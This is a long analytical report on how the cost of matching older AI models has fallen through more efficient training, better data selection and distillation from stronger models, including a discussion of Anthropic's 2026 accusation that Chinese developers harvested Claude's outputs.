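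Epoch AI compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same compute, and found that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. To get that rate, it related the MMLU scores of OpenAI's earlier non-reasoning models to their pre-training compute. It used the resulting curve to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score.

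Over five and a quarter years, those rates compound to savings of about 38-fold and 4,700-fold. If the same savings applied at GPT-3's level, matching it would now take between 6.6 × 10¹⁹ and 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The lower figure is hard to believe because it is only 1.5 times the compute nanochat used to match GPT-2. The higher figure is more plausible and would cost about $16,000 at the October 2026 H100 rental price of $1.90 per 10¹⁸ FLOP.

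Even $16,000 is an extrapolation, because gpt-oss-20b is much better than GPT-3 and its training didn't stop at GPT-3's level. It is also a reasoning model, so some of its advantage comes from using more computation per answer. OpenAI released the weights but not the training data, so outsiders can't repeat the run to check its cost.

### Models at GPT-4's level

The evidence at GPT-4's level comes from companies building products, not from people trying to copy GPT-4 as cheaply as possible. DeepSeek-V3's final training run would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices. The model used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 6.4 times less than GPT-4, and came out 21 months later. Because V3 is also the better model, the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level halved faster than once every 7.9 months.

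Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used less than a quarter of V3's training compute. Its 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP would cost about $1.5 million at October's H100 rental price. But its scores depend on long reasoning, and how it compares with GPT-4 depends heavily on the test. Neither company has released its training data, so neither model comes with a complete recipe like nanochat's.

### The price of finding the recipe

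Anyone can rent a server, run nanochat's published script and check the bill, so nanochat is better evidence of a real saving than a line fitted to compute estimates. But the bill covers only the last run. METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs roughly $2,500 in human labour, while the run itself costs less than a dollar. At that rate, halving the time again would cost about $170,000 in labour.

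METR also tried paying for agents instead of people. After spending more than $10,000 on agent runs, it estimated that agents were cheaper only for budgets below a threshold somewhere between $0 and $3,000. A builder who copies the finished code avoids these costs, provided the code works for the model they want. The nanochat rules make this more likely by requiring improvements to work at several model sizes, although all of those sizes are far smaller than a frontier model.

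The measured cost also depends on the choice of target. Karpathy chose CORE years after OpenAI trained GPT-2, and nanochat's developers could select training text that suits such tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, without knowing that CORE would be the measure. A rebuild that also had to match GPT-2 at predicting those pages might cost considerably more than $40. A stricter trial would fix the tests before anyone started training and repeat the comparison for a model of GPT-3's size.

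## Better training data as a source of savings

Under the 6ND rule, training on a token costs the same whether it comes from a clear explanation of photosynthesis or a cookie notice. A developer who replaces useless text with useful text can reach the same score with fewer tokens and pay for less computing. Developers delete duplicates and junk, train classifiers to pick out good pages, and adjust the proportions of each kind of text in the training data. They also rewrite web pages and add synthetic text generated by another model. Most estimates of software progress combine the savings from this work with those from better algorithms.

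### From web pages to a training set

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran 416 experiments to find the best ways to select text from it. At each model size, they kept the design and training settings fixed, so differences in the models' scores came mainly from the text. Their final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens, or about 1.6%.

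The pipeline first extracts the readable text from each page's code. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version, but using a better extraction program raised a small model's CORE score from 20.7 to 24.1. CORE is the set of 22 tests that nanochat also uses, scored here on a scale of 0 to 100.

Li and colleagues next apply simple rules borrowed from RefinedWeb, an older dataset. The rules discard pages that aren't in English, contain too much repeated text or lack common words such as "the" and "of". *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied these rules to a sample of Common Crawl, and only 13% of the tokens remained. Another program then removes documents and paragraphs that nearly duplicate others.

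The last step used fastText, a simple classifier that judges a document by its words and word pairs. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. The other half were random pages that had passed the earlier steps. The classifier scored all the remaining documents, and the researchers kept the top 10%.

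The choice of good examples for training the classifier matters a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 on CORE with these examples, but only 35.7 when the classifier learned from Wikipedia instead. Keeping the top 20% of documents instead of the top 10% lowered the score to 38.7. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality were of little use for finding good training text.

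### How much the selection saves

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from the DCLM-Baseline dataset, with some code and mathematics added. The model scored 64% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the training compute.

That comparison exaggerates what better text can save. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, and by that point each extra token added very little. Meta could have stopped much earlier and lost only a few points, even with its own data.

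Controlled comparisons give smaller savings. With the same training recipe, a model scored 44.1 on CORE after 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline and 41.9 after 280 billion tokens of another dataset, FineWeb-Edu. DCLM-Baseline therefore saved more than half the compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares data selection methods using more than 500 training runs. Training on text chosen by a newer method needed 4.7 times less compute than training on text without a final classifier step, and 1.8 or 2.5 times less than training on text chosen with DCLM's classifier, depending on the source text. Dividing these figures suggests that DCLM's classifier alone reduces compute by a factor of about 1.9 to 2.6.

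Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built FineWeb-Edu by asking a Llama 3 model to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages it rated 3 or higher, which reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the same score took about 300 billion tokens of the next-best public dataset on that test. This is about an eightfold saving in training tokens, but the score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

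### Duplicates, mixtures and rewriting

Removing duplicates has less predictable effects. Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots they used, which cut the text from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but hardly improved the model. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% they removed, because it contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages presumably stay online and reappear in later snapshots. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot kept 20 trillion tokens and produced a better model.

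Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) report much larger savings in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of web text and estimated that removing exact duplicates cuts the compute needed 100-fold, although it removes only 17% of the text, and that removing near-copies as well cuts it 300-fold. These figures come from curves extended far beyond the models they trained, and they are inconsistent with another estimate in the paper, that removing near-copies is ten times as efficient as exact deduplication, which would imply a 1,000-fold saving.

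The best mixture of training data depends on how good the web text already is. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of their training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources, the CORE score rose by 2.2 points for a lightly filtered dataset but fell by 1.2 points for the more heavily filtered DCLM-Baseline. Ardalani and colleagues found that mixing original pages with versions rewritten by a language model works better than using either alone, though the best proportions change with scale.

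### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

Beren Millidge's essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that much of the progress researchers credit to algorithms, after accounting for compute, comes from better data. Millidge would divide progress into compute, algorithms and data. In Millidge's view, few recent algorithmic changes had a large effect, apart from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and a better middle stage of training, and both of those depend heavily on data.

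Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. Its design and training setup are nearly the same as those of Meta's older Llama 2, yet it performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to training data that closely matches the mathematics, code and knowledge questions used to test models. Llama 2 may well do better on material that isn't tested, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

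The example doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's datasets are also larger, and training a model of the same size on more tokens takes more compute. Millidge admits that the argument rests mostly on experience in the field and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind. (Patel here is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the analyst who studied DeepSeek's costs.) For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text improves a model. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes the same idea, in which the classifier's examples of good text come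 from text that has already improved a trained model.

Patel and Han trained combinations of recipes and datasets at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination, they searched for the best balance of model size and tokens. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, because comparing loss is unfair when models are trained on different text. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score as the 2019 one.

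| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total saving | Yearly saving | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12 times | 1.51 times (1.45 to 1.57) | 20 months |
| Model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times (1.19 to 1.29) | 38 months |
| Both together | About 15 times | 1.57 times (1.49 to 1.65) | 18 months |

The combined total is calculated from the yearly rate. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the two separate gains added together.

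Combining the newest recipe with the newest data reduces the compute needed by a factor of 15, well below the factor of 44 expected if the separate savings multiplied. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and found that a model adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variance in scores. Such a model can fit the whole grid well and still overestimate how well the newest recipe and newest data perform together. They also trained each combination only once. The joint rate of 1.57 times a year is therefore the safest figure to use, and it is close to the yearly fall of about 1.5 times in the FLOP needed to match GPT-2.

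Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Many innovations in model design made larger runs possible by keeping training stable or saving memory, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit. Their largest run used about 1/31,000 of GPT-3's compute and would cost around $19 at October's H100 rental price. They also used the same tokenizer throughout, which excluded any gains from better ways of splitting text.

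The paper lists several other weaknesses. The learning rate was the main setting tuned, and choosing a different recipe or dataset for a given year could change the results. Two entries did worse than their predecessors. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and parliamentary debates, scored below OpenWebText, and the GPT-NeoX recipe fell behind GPT-2's at the largest budget. The savings for both are extrapolated. A coding test would probably have favoured different datasets, and the study leaves out synthetic text, expert-written data and reinforcement learning.

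### Better text or better use of it

Much of the apparent data progress may come from using text better rather than from higher-quality text. For GPT-2, Hans Gundlach attributes a factor of only 2 to 4 to text quality and much of the rest to repeated passes over the same text. OpenAI could have saved much of that compute with text of the same quality by using a larger set of similar pages, making a single pass over them, and better balancing model size and data.

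Patel and Han's results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. They still found a 12-fold saving, even though they chose an efficient model size for every dataset and needed to repeat little or no data. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, their largest runs needed only about 6 billion tokens, and the smallest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion.

The share of a published rate that better data could explain also depends on what the researchers measured. One reader of Millidge's essay pointed out that Ho and colleagues based their estimate of a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 on loss on old collections of text. Training on exam-like material would do little to lower that loss. Better data is a more plausible explanation for the faster rates based on benchmark scores, and Gundlach also finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath.

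### Text that resembles the tests

Educational web pages may save compute partly because they look like exam questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tests this idea. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard tests and trained models on the top 10%. This method produced the 4.7-fold saving over text prepared without a final classifier step.

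| Test | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.4 times |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 9.5 times |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 5.2 times |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 2.8 times |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 1.8 times |

The model trained this way scored highest on the ten target tests but third on 39 others, where it scored 44.2 to DCLM-Baseline's 46.3, so part of its saving was specific to the target tests. The researchers then selected pages that resembled the 39 other tests instead. The resulting model slightly beat DCLM-Baseline on the original ten, 65.0 to 64.8, even though its text wasn't chosen to match them. Matching text to a wide range of tests therefore seems to improve models more generally.

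Leaked test questions don't explain the gains either. Li and colleagues removed passages from DCLM-Baseline that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, and the scores rose slightly.

Filtering still improves some abilities and weakens others. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu predict Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than models trained on ordinary FineWeb, but predict Reddit posts and general web pages worse. A researcher who measured loss only on general web text could conclude that the educational filter had wasted compute. A classifier's score also isn't a pure measure of quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) shows that a classifier trained to separate good examples from web pages gives extra weight to the good examples least like the rest of the web.

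### Whether the savings survive at scale

Li and colleagues found that the best datasets for small models were usually also the best for larger ones. Their ranking of ten methods at 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking at 7 billion. Ardalani and colleagues found that the curves for different datasets often cross, so the best dataset at one scale may not be the best at another.

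One such change is well documented, which is that larger runs benefit from looser filters. In the test-matching experiments, keeping the top 3% of text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, and keeping the top 30% worked best at 10²³. The researchers fitted a formula to this trend:

percentage of text to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the training compute in FLOP. At GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the formula would keep about 86% of the text, so the filter would do very little. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest runs behind the fitted curves used 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The text had also already been through basic cleaning. And for models of a fixed size that train on more and more tokens, as many commercial models do, the best filter loosens much more slowly.

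Mohri and colleagues tested whether a large enough training run needs filtered data. They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and compared models trained on all of it with models trained on five filtered versions. At 15 million parameters, models trained on four of the filtered versions still performed better than the model trained on the raw text. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the raw text performed better after enough passes over the data. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had randomly shuffled.

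They estimate that training on their unfiltered 240-trillion-token archive would not beat training on the text kept by the RefinedWeb rules until about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. They extrapolated this figure from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Reproducing a past frontier model takes far less than 10³⁰ FLOP, and at that smaller scale filtering still saves compute.

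The more immediate limit is repetition, because a developer who wanted to train on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V3 did, would have to use the text in a filtered dataset several times. The table includes the top tenth of Nemotron-CC, a cleaned web dataset that also contains rewritten text.

| Dataset | Tokens | Passes needed for 14.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 1 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 4 |
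| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 11 |
| Top tenth of Nemotron-CC | 0.63 trillion | 23 |

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) cites earlier work in which models could repeat a dataset about four times before further passes began to help less. Its own experiments show that repeating too small a part of DCLM-Baseline can work worse than a single pass over the larger, less filtered text it came from. DCLM-Baseline is therefore barely large enough for a run like V3's, and FineWeb-Edu is too small.

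Hidden copies make the supply of unique text smaller than it looks. *InfoLaw* (2026) started with 15 trillion tokens of English web text, and removing near-copies across all snapshots left 3.7 trillion. Its experiments also show that ordinary scaling laws, which work well when no text repeats, become unreliable when some does.

The supply of good text limits frontier companies more than followers. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for the whole internet, most of which would fail a strict filter. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that filtering can only bring training data closer to the best that people have already written. Once developers have found most of that text, better filters can't keep producing savings at the same rate. A follower's data needs stay fixed. GPT-3, for example, trained on 300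 billion tokens, and DCLM-Baseline contains more than 12 times as many.

### What better data costs

Selecting text also takes computing. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 H100-hours to apply their educational classifier to FineWeb, or about $16,000 at October's rental price. Training models to test their choices took another 80,000 hours, or about $220,000. Training one model like these, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 350 billion tokens takes only about 2,500 hours at 40% utilisation. A builder who wants only one such model would lose money by repeating this work, but the cost is small when many builders share the dataset or one builder uses it for a very large run.

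Data from experts costs much more. Forethought describes an OpenAI project that reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Companies such as Mechanize turn real software into reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic checks on a model's work. Millidge puts the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of training data, at around $1 billion each, and believes most of it comes from large AI companies. For comparison, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024.

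Because of these payments, the total cost of training falls less than the compute needed. Suppose better data reduces the computing bill for a model from $12 million to $1 million, but the data costs $2 million. The compute needed has fallen 12-fold, but the total cost has fallen only fourfold. Estimates of software progress measure the fall in compute. Most cost estimates, including the estimates of development cost by Cottier and colleagues, leave out data purchases, so they can't show how much of the saving on compute was spent on data instead.

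### Who receives the savings

Anyone can download DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, along with the software that produced them. Their makers paid for the experiments once, so later developers save compute without paying for that work again. For example, switching to another dataset cut nanochat's record training time by 27%.

Frontier companies share much less. Penedo and colleagues describe data selection as a closely guarded trade secret, even at companies that release their models' weights. The free datasets cover some fields poorly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on DCLM-Baseline are weaker at code and mathematics. A small developer who wants those abilities has to add other public datasets, pay for new data or generate training examples with a stronger model.

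## Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer avoids some of the computing and experiments that the teacher's developer paid for. Distillation probably cuts training costs several-fold for a model with broad abilities, but it can cut them more than 100-fold for a narrow skill such as competition mathematics.

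Researchers use the word "distillation" for two methods of training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. In the older method, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer. In the method most outside developers use, the student trains on text the teacher has written.

### Matching a teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) point out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers contain useful information. For a photograph of a BMW, a good image classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a much larger one than it gives "carrot". A student model trained only on the label "BMW" can't learn from it that one mistake is more reasonable than the other.

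Such small probabilities have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them with a setting called the temperature, T:

probability of answer i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the model's raw score for answer i, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose that at the normal temperature of 1, the teacher gives "BMW" a probability of 99.9%, "garbage truck" 0.1% and "carrot" 0.001%. At a temperature of 5, the probabilities become about 74%, 19% and 7%. The student trains on these softened probabilities and returns to a temperature of 1 after training.

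Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted one setting to correct for the missing digit, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s, because it had learned from the large network's probabilities which other digits looked a little like a 3.

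The best-known early example in language models is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's BERT. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. It scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, which was 97% of BERT's score of 79.5.

Training DistilBERT took about 3% of the compute used to train RoBERTa, a later model of the same type as BERT. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on eight Nvidia V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours, and compared this with RoBERTa, which took 1,024 V100s for a day. Epoch AI says the 3% is relative to BERT, but the DistilBERT paper doesn't support that because it gives no compute figure for BERT. RoBERTa's developers trained it for much longer than Google trained BERT, so the saving relative to BERT was smaller.

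DistilBERT also started with a copy of half of BERT's layers. When Sanh and colleagues started from random weights instead, the score fell by 3.7 points. Removing the training on the teacher's probabilities lowered it by only 3.0 points.

Outsiders who pay to use a closed model can't see its layers or full probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies selling access to their models don't expose the information the older method needs. Outsiders have to train on the model's text instead, which Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, prefers to call synthetic data.

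### Learning from worked solutions

A written answer shows only the tokens that the teacher chose, so it lacks the extra information in the teacher's probabilities. It can still teach more per token than ordinary text because it can include the steps that lead to an answer. A web page might give only the answer to a mathematics problem, while a reasoning model's solution includes setting up the equation, trying a method, finding a mistake and checking the result. Each step is a training example that also applies to other problems. DeepSeek found that people often leave reflection and verification out of the solutions they write.

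A developer can also discard bad solutions. DeepSeek built the training set described in *DeepSeek-R1* by having a version of its reasoning model attempt each problem several times and keeping only the correct, readable answers. That produced about 600,000 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. Another 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing and translation. The whole set holds about 4.3 billion tokens, an average of 5,355 per example.

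DeepSeek then fine-tuned several existing models on this set, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. It made two to three passes over the set and used no reinforcement learning. The table shows the models' scores on AIME 2024 (a hard school mathematics competition), MATH-500 (mostly easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond. It also includes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, for comparison.

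| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion in use, 671 billion in total | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

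The smallest student scores 10 points lower than the largest on MATH-500, 28 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 44 points lower on AIME. It still easily beats GPT-4o in mathematics, but its GPQA Diamond score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

DeepSeek built the two smallest students on versions of Qwen2.5 that specialise in mathematics, which could have lowered their science scores, so the comparison between sizes is imperfect. The specialisation probably isn't the main cause of their lower scores, since a student built on Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.0% on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

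Fine-tuning these models took little compute. By the 6ND rule, training the 32-billion-parameter student for two to three passes over 4.3 billion tokens takes 1.7 × 10²¹ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 40% utilisation and the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek uses in its accounts, that costs about $2,300 to $3,500. The smallest student would cost less than $200. DeepSeek spent another $10,000 creating the examples, which it used to train all the students.

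DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model without a teacher, using only reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, well below the distilled version. DeepSeek doesn't give the cost of this run, but it may have cost about as much as R1-Zero, a $202,000 run with about as many steps and a similar number of parameters used per token. For a model of this size, distillation was both cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning alone.

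### Reasoning models for under $1,000

In early 2025 several groups reported making reasoning models for less than $1,000. Two of the best known were s1, mainly by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington, and Sky-T1, by a group at Berkeley. Both groups fine-tuned the same free model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on worked solutions written by another model.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model solve them. They removed badly formatted questions and any that two Qwen models could solve, then chose 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects, favouring problems with long solutions. Fine-tuning on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost $19 at October's rental price.

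Sky-T1's developers used 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba also gives away. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 394 H100-hours to train on their full set of 59,000 examples. At the same rate, 17,000 examples would take about 114 H100-hours and cost about $310.

| Model | Examples from a teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting point | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
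| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | Not published | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

Sky-T1 roughly matched o1-preview on AIME, and s1 beat o1-preview on both mathematics tests. On GPQA Diamond, however, s1 trailed o1-preview by 14 points and Sky-T1 trailed it by more than 16. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and s1's lead over o1-preview on that test amounts to fewer than four problems.

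Part of s1's score comes from extra computation when the model is used. When the model is about to end its reasoning, a program adds the word "Wait", and the model continues and sometimes corrects itself. Without this trick, s1 scored 50.0% on AIME.

The $19 paid only for the final training run. Muennighoff and colleagues also had to generate and grade tens of thousands of solutions before choosing the 1,000, and that choice mattered. A model trained on 1,000 randomly picked examples scored 36.7% on AIME, while one trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3%, about the same as the model trained on the chosen 1,000.

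The largest cost left out of s1's fine-tuning figure is the cost of training its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model in the same family, took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter model on as much text, it used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is several hundred thousand times the cost of s1's fine-tuning.

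Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the base model had already learned to reason from the huge amount of text it was pre-trained on, and that their examples only activated the ability. The student improved greatly even though their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, which supports this view. The student seems to have learned the habit of working through a problem at length, more than any particular mathematics. If so, spending the same $19 on training a weak base model would achieve little.

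### Savings across a broad range of skills

A company needs more than high mathematics scores to compete with the frontier. In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considered whether a company with a tenth of a frontier company's compute could make up the difference by training on the frontier company's outputs.

Ho compared R1's Qwen students with models trained in the usual way. The students' scores on GPQA Diamond would have taken several times as much pre-training compute without a teacher, and their MATH scores at least a hundred times as much. Ho thinks the gap between these two numbers is a reason to distrust any estimate from a single test. (The essay also states that the students saw R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes training only on written samples. The gains are therefore available to anyone who can get the text.)

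Ho has two pieces of evidence for broad skills. The first is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Ho treats a factor of 6 as the most that distillation could have contributed.

Even that factor leaves out the cost of generating the teacher models' outputs. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes that the team used millions of GPU-hours to generate synthetic data. DeepSeek-V3's whole training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours. The two projects used different chips, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but paying for this much synthetic text could use up a large part of what a developer saves on training.

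Ho's other evidence is OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from its larger ones. Because the mini models run so fast, Ho thinks they have several times fewer parameters. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tests that depend on remembering facts.

From this evidence, Ho guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, but probably not tenfold, and can cut it by much more for a few narrow skills. Ho would also be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. The guess is reasonable, but it rests on measurements of different savings. Distillation reduced tokens for Olmo 3 and parameters for the mini models, and nobody has trained the same broad model with and without a teacher to compare the total costs.

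### Anthropic's accusation

Distillation became a political dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms of service by collecting Claude's answers to train their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, politically sensitive questions |
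| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, data analysis, operating computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools as an agent |

Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's effort while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic argues that the three companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models, and so is not evidence against export controls on chips. Anthropic has long supported those controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its statement also includes no measurement of how much the rival models improved.

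OpenAI had made a similar charge against DeepSeek when R1 came out. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek responds to part of the charge, writing that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. If so, a developer can benefit from a stronger model's outputs without ever querying that model.

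Lambert doubts that the exchanges with Claude explain much. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot's and MiniMax's would total 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens. But extra data from a strong teacher model sometimes makes a student model worse, and working out how to use it is itself a research problem.

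Lambert expects the effect on DeepSeek to be negligible because 150,000 exchanges are so few, but the number alone doesn't prove this. Under the same assumption about length, the exchanges would contain 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4.3 billion used to train R1's student models, and s1 improved after training on only 1,000 examples. A better reason to expect little effect is that DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model that could write its own solutions, so it had less to gain from another model's.

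In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren Millidge (2026) agrees with Lambert that reinforcement learning now produces most of the gains. In that stage, a model must learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. A teacher's solutions mainly help at the start, when the student succeeds too rarely to learn from its successes. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that this help isn't essential, raising the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% with reinforcement learning alone.

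Millidge sees distillation as a cheap substitute for human experts. American companies pay people to solve problems and write down their reasoning, while Chinese companies and Millidge's employer, Zyphra, get much of the same benefit from models at a far lower price. If this is right, a company that lost access to its teacher model would pay more for data and be delayed somewhat, but it could still make progress. Interconnected (a different newsletter from Interconnects) also predicts a temporary setback, which would hurt small independent companies most.

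### How developers used teachers in 2026

Unlike s1, the strongest results of 2026 come from companies that trained large models of their own and used a teacher for one stage of training. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently, then used text from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning. It could do this legally because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs.

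Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models in July. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, argues that distillation alone can't easily explain so small a gap, and also credits China's talent and investment. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 too late for it to have had much influence on Kimi K3.

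Lambert describes a typical fine-tuning set as about a million questions with good answers. A stronger model's outputs help most when a developer moves into a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. After training on them, the developer still has to generate and filter more data, then train the model extensively by reinforcement learning. As the reinforcement learning stage has grown, the stronger model's outputs have contributed a smaller share of the final performance.

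The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert reports that people building open training sets have struggled to get better results from the newest models than from smaller ones. A developer without access to frontier models may therefore lose less than Anthropic's argument implies, particularly if it can use an open model as the teacher.

### What a teacher can't provide

Distillation makes a capability cheaper only after someone has built a model that has it. The first company to reach a new capability level has no stronger model to copy, so it must pay for the discovery. DeepSeek likewise concluded from its experiments that further advances may need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

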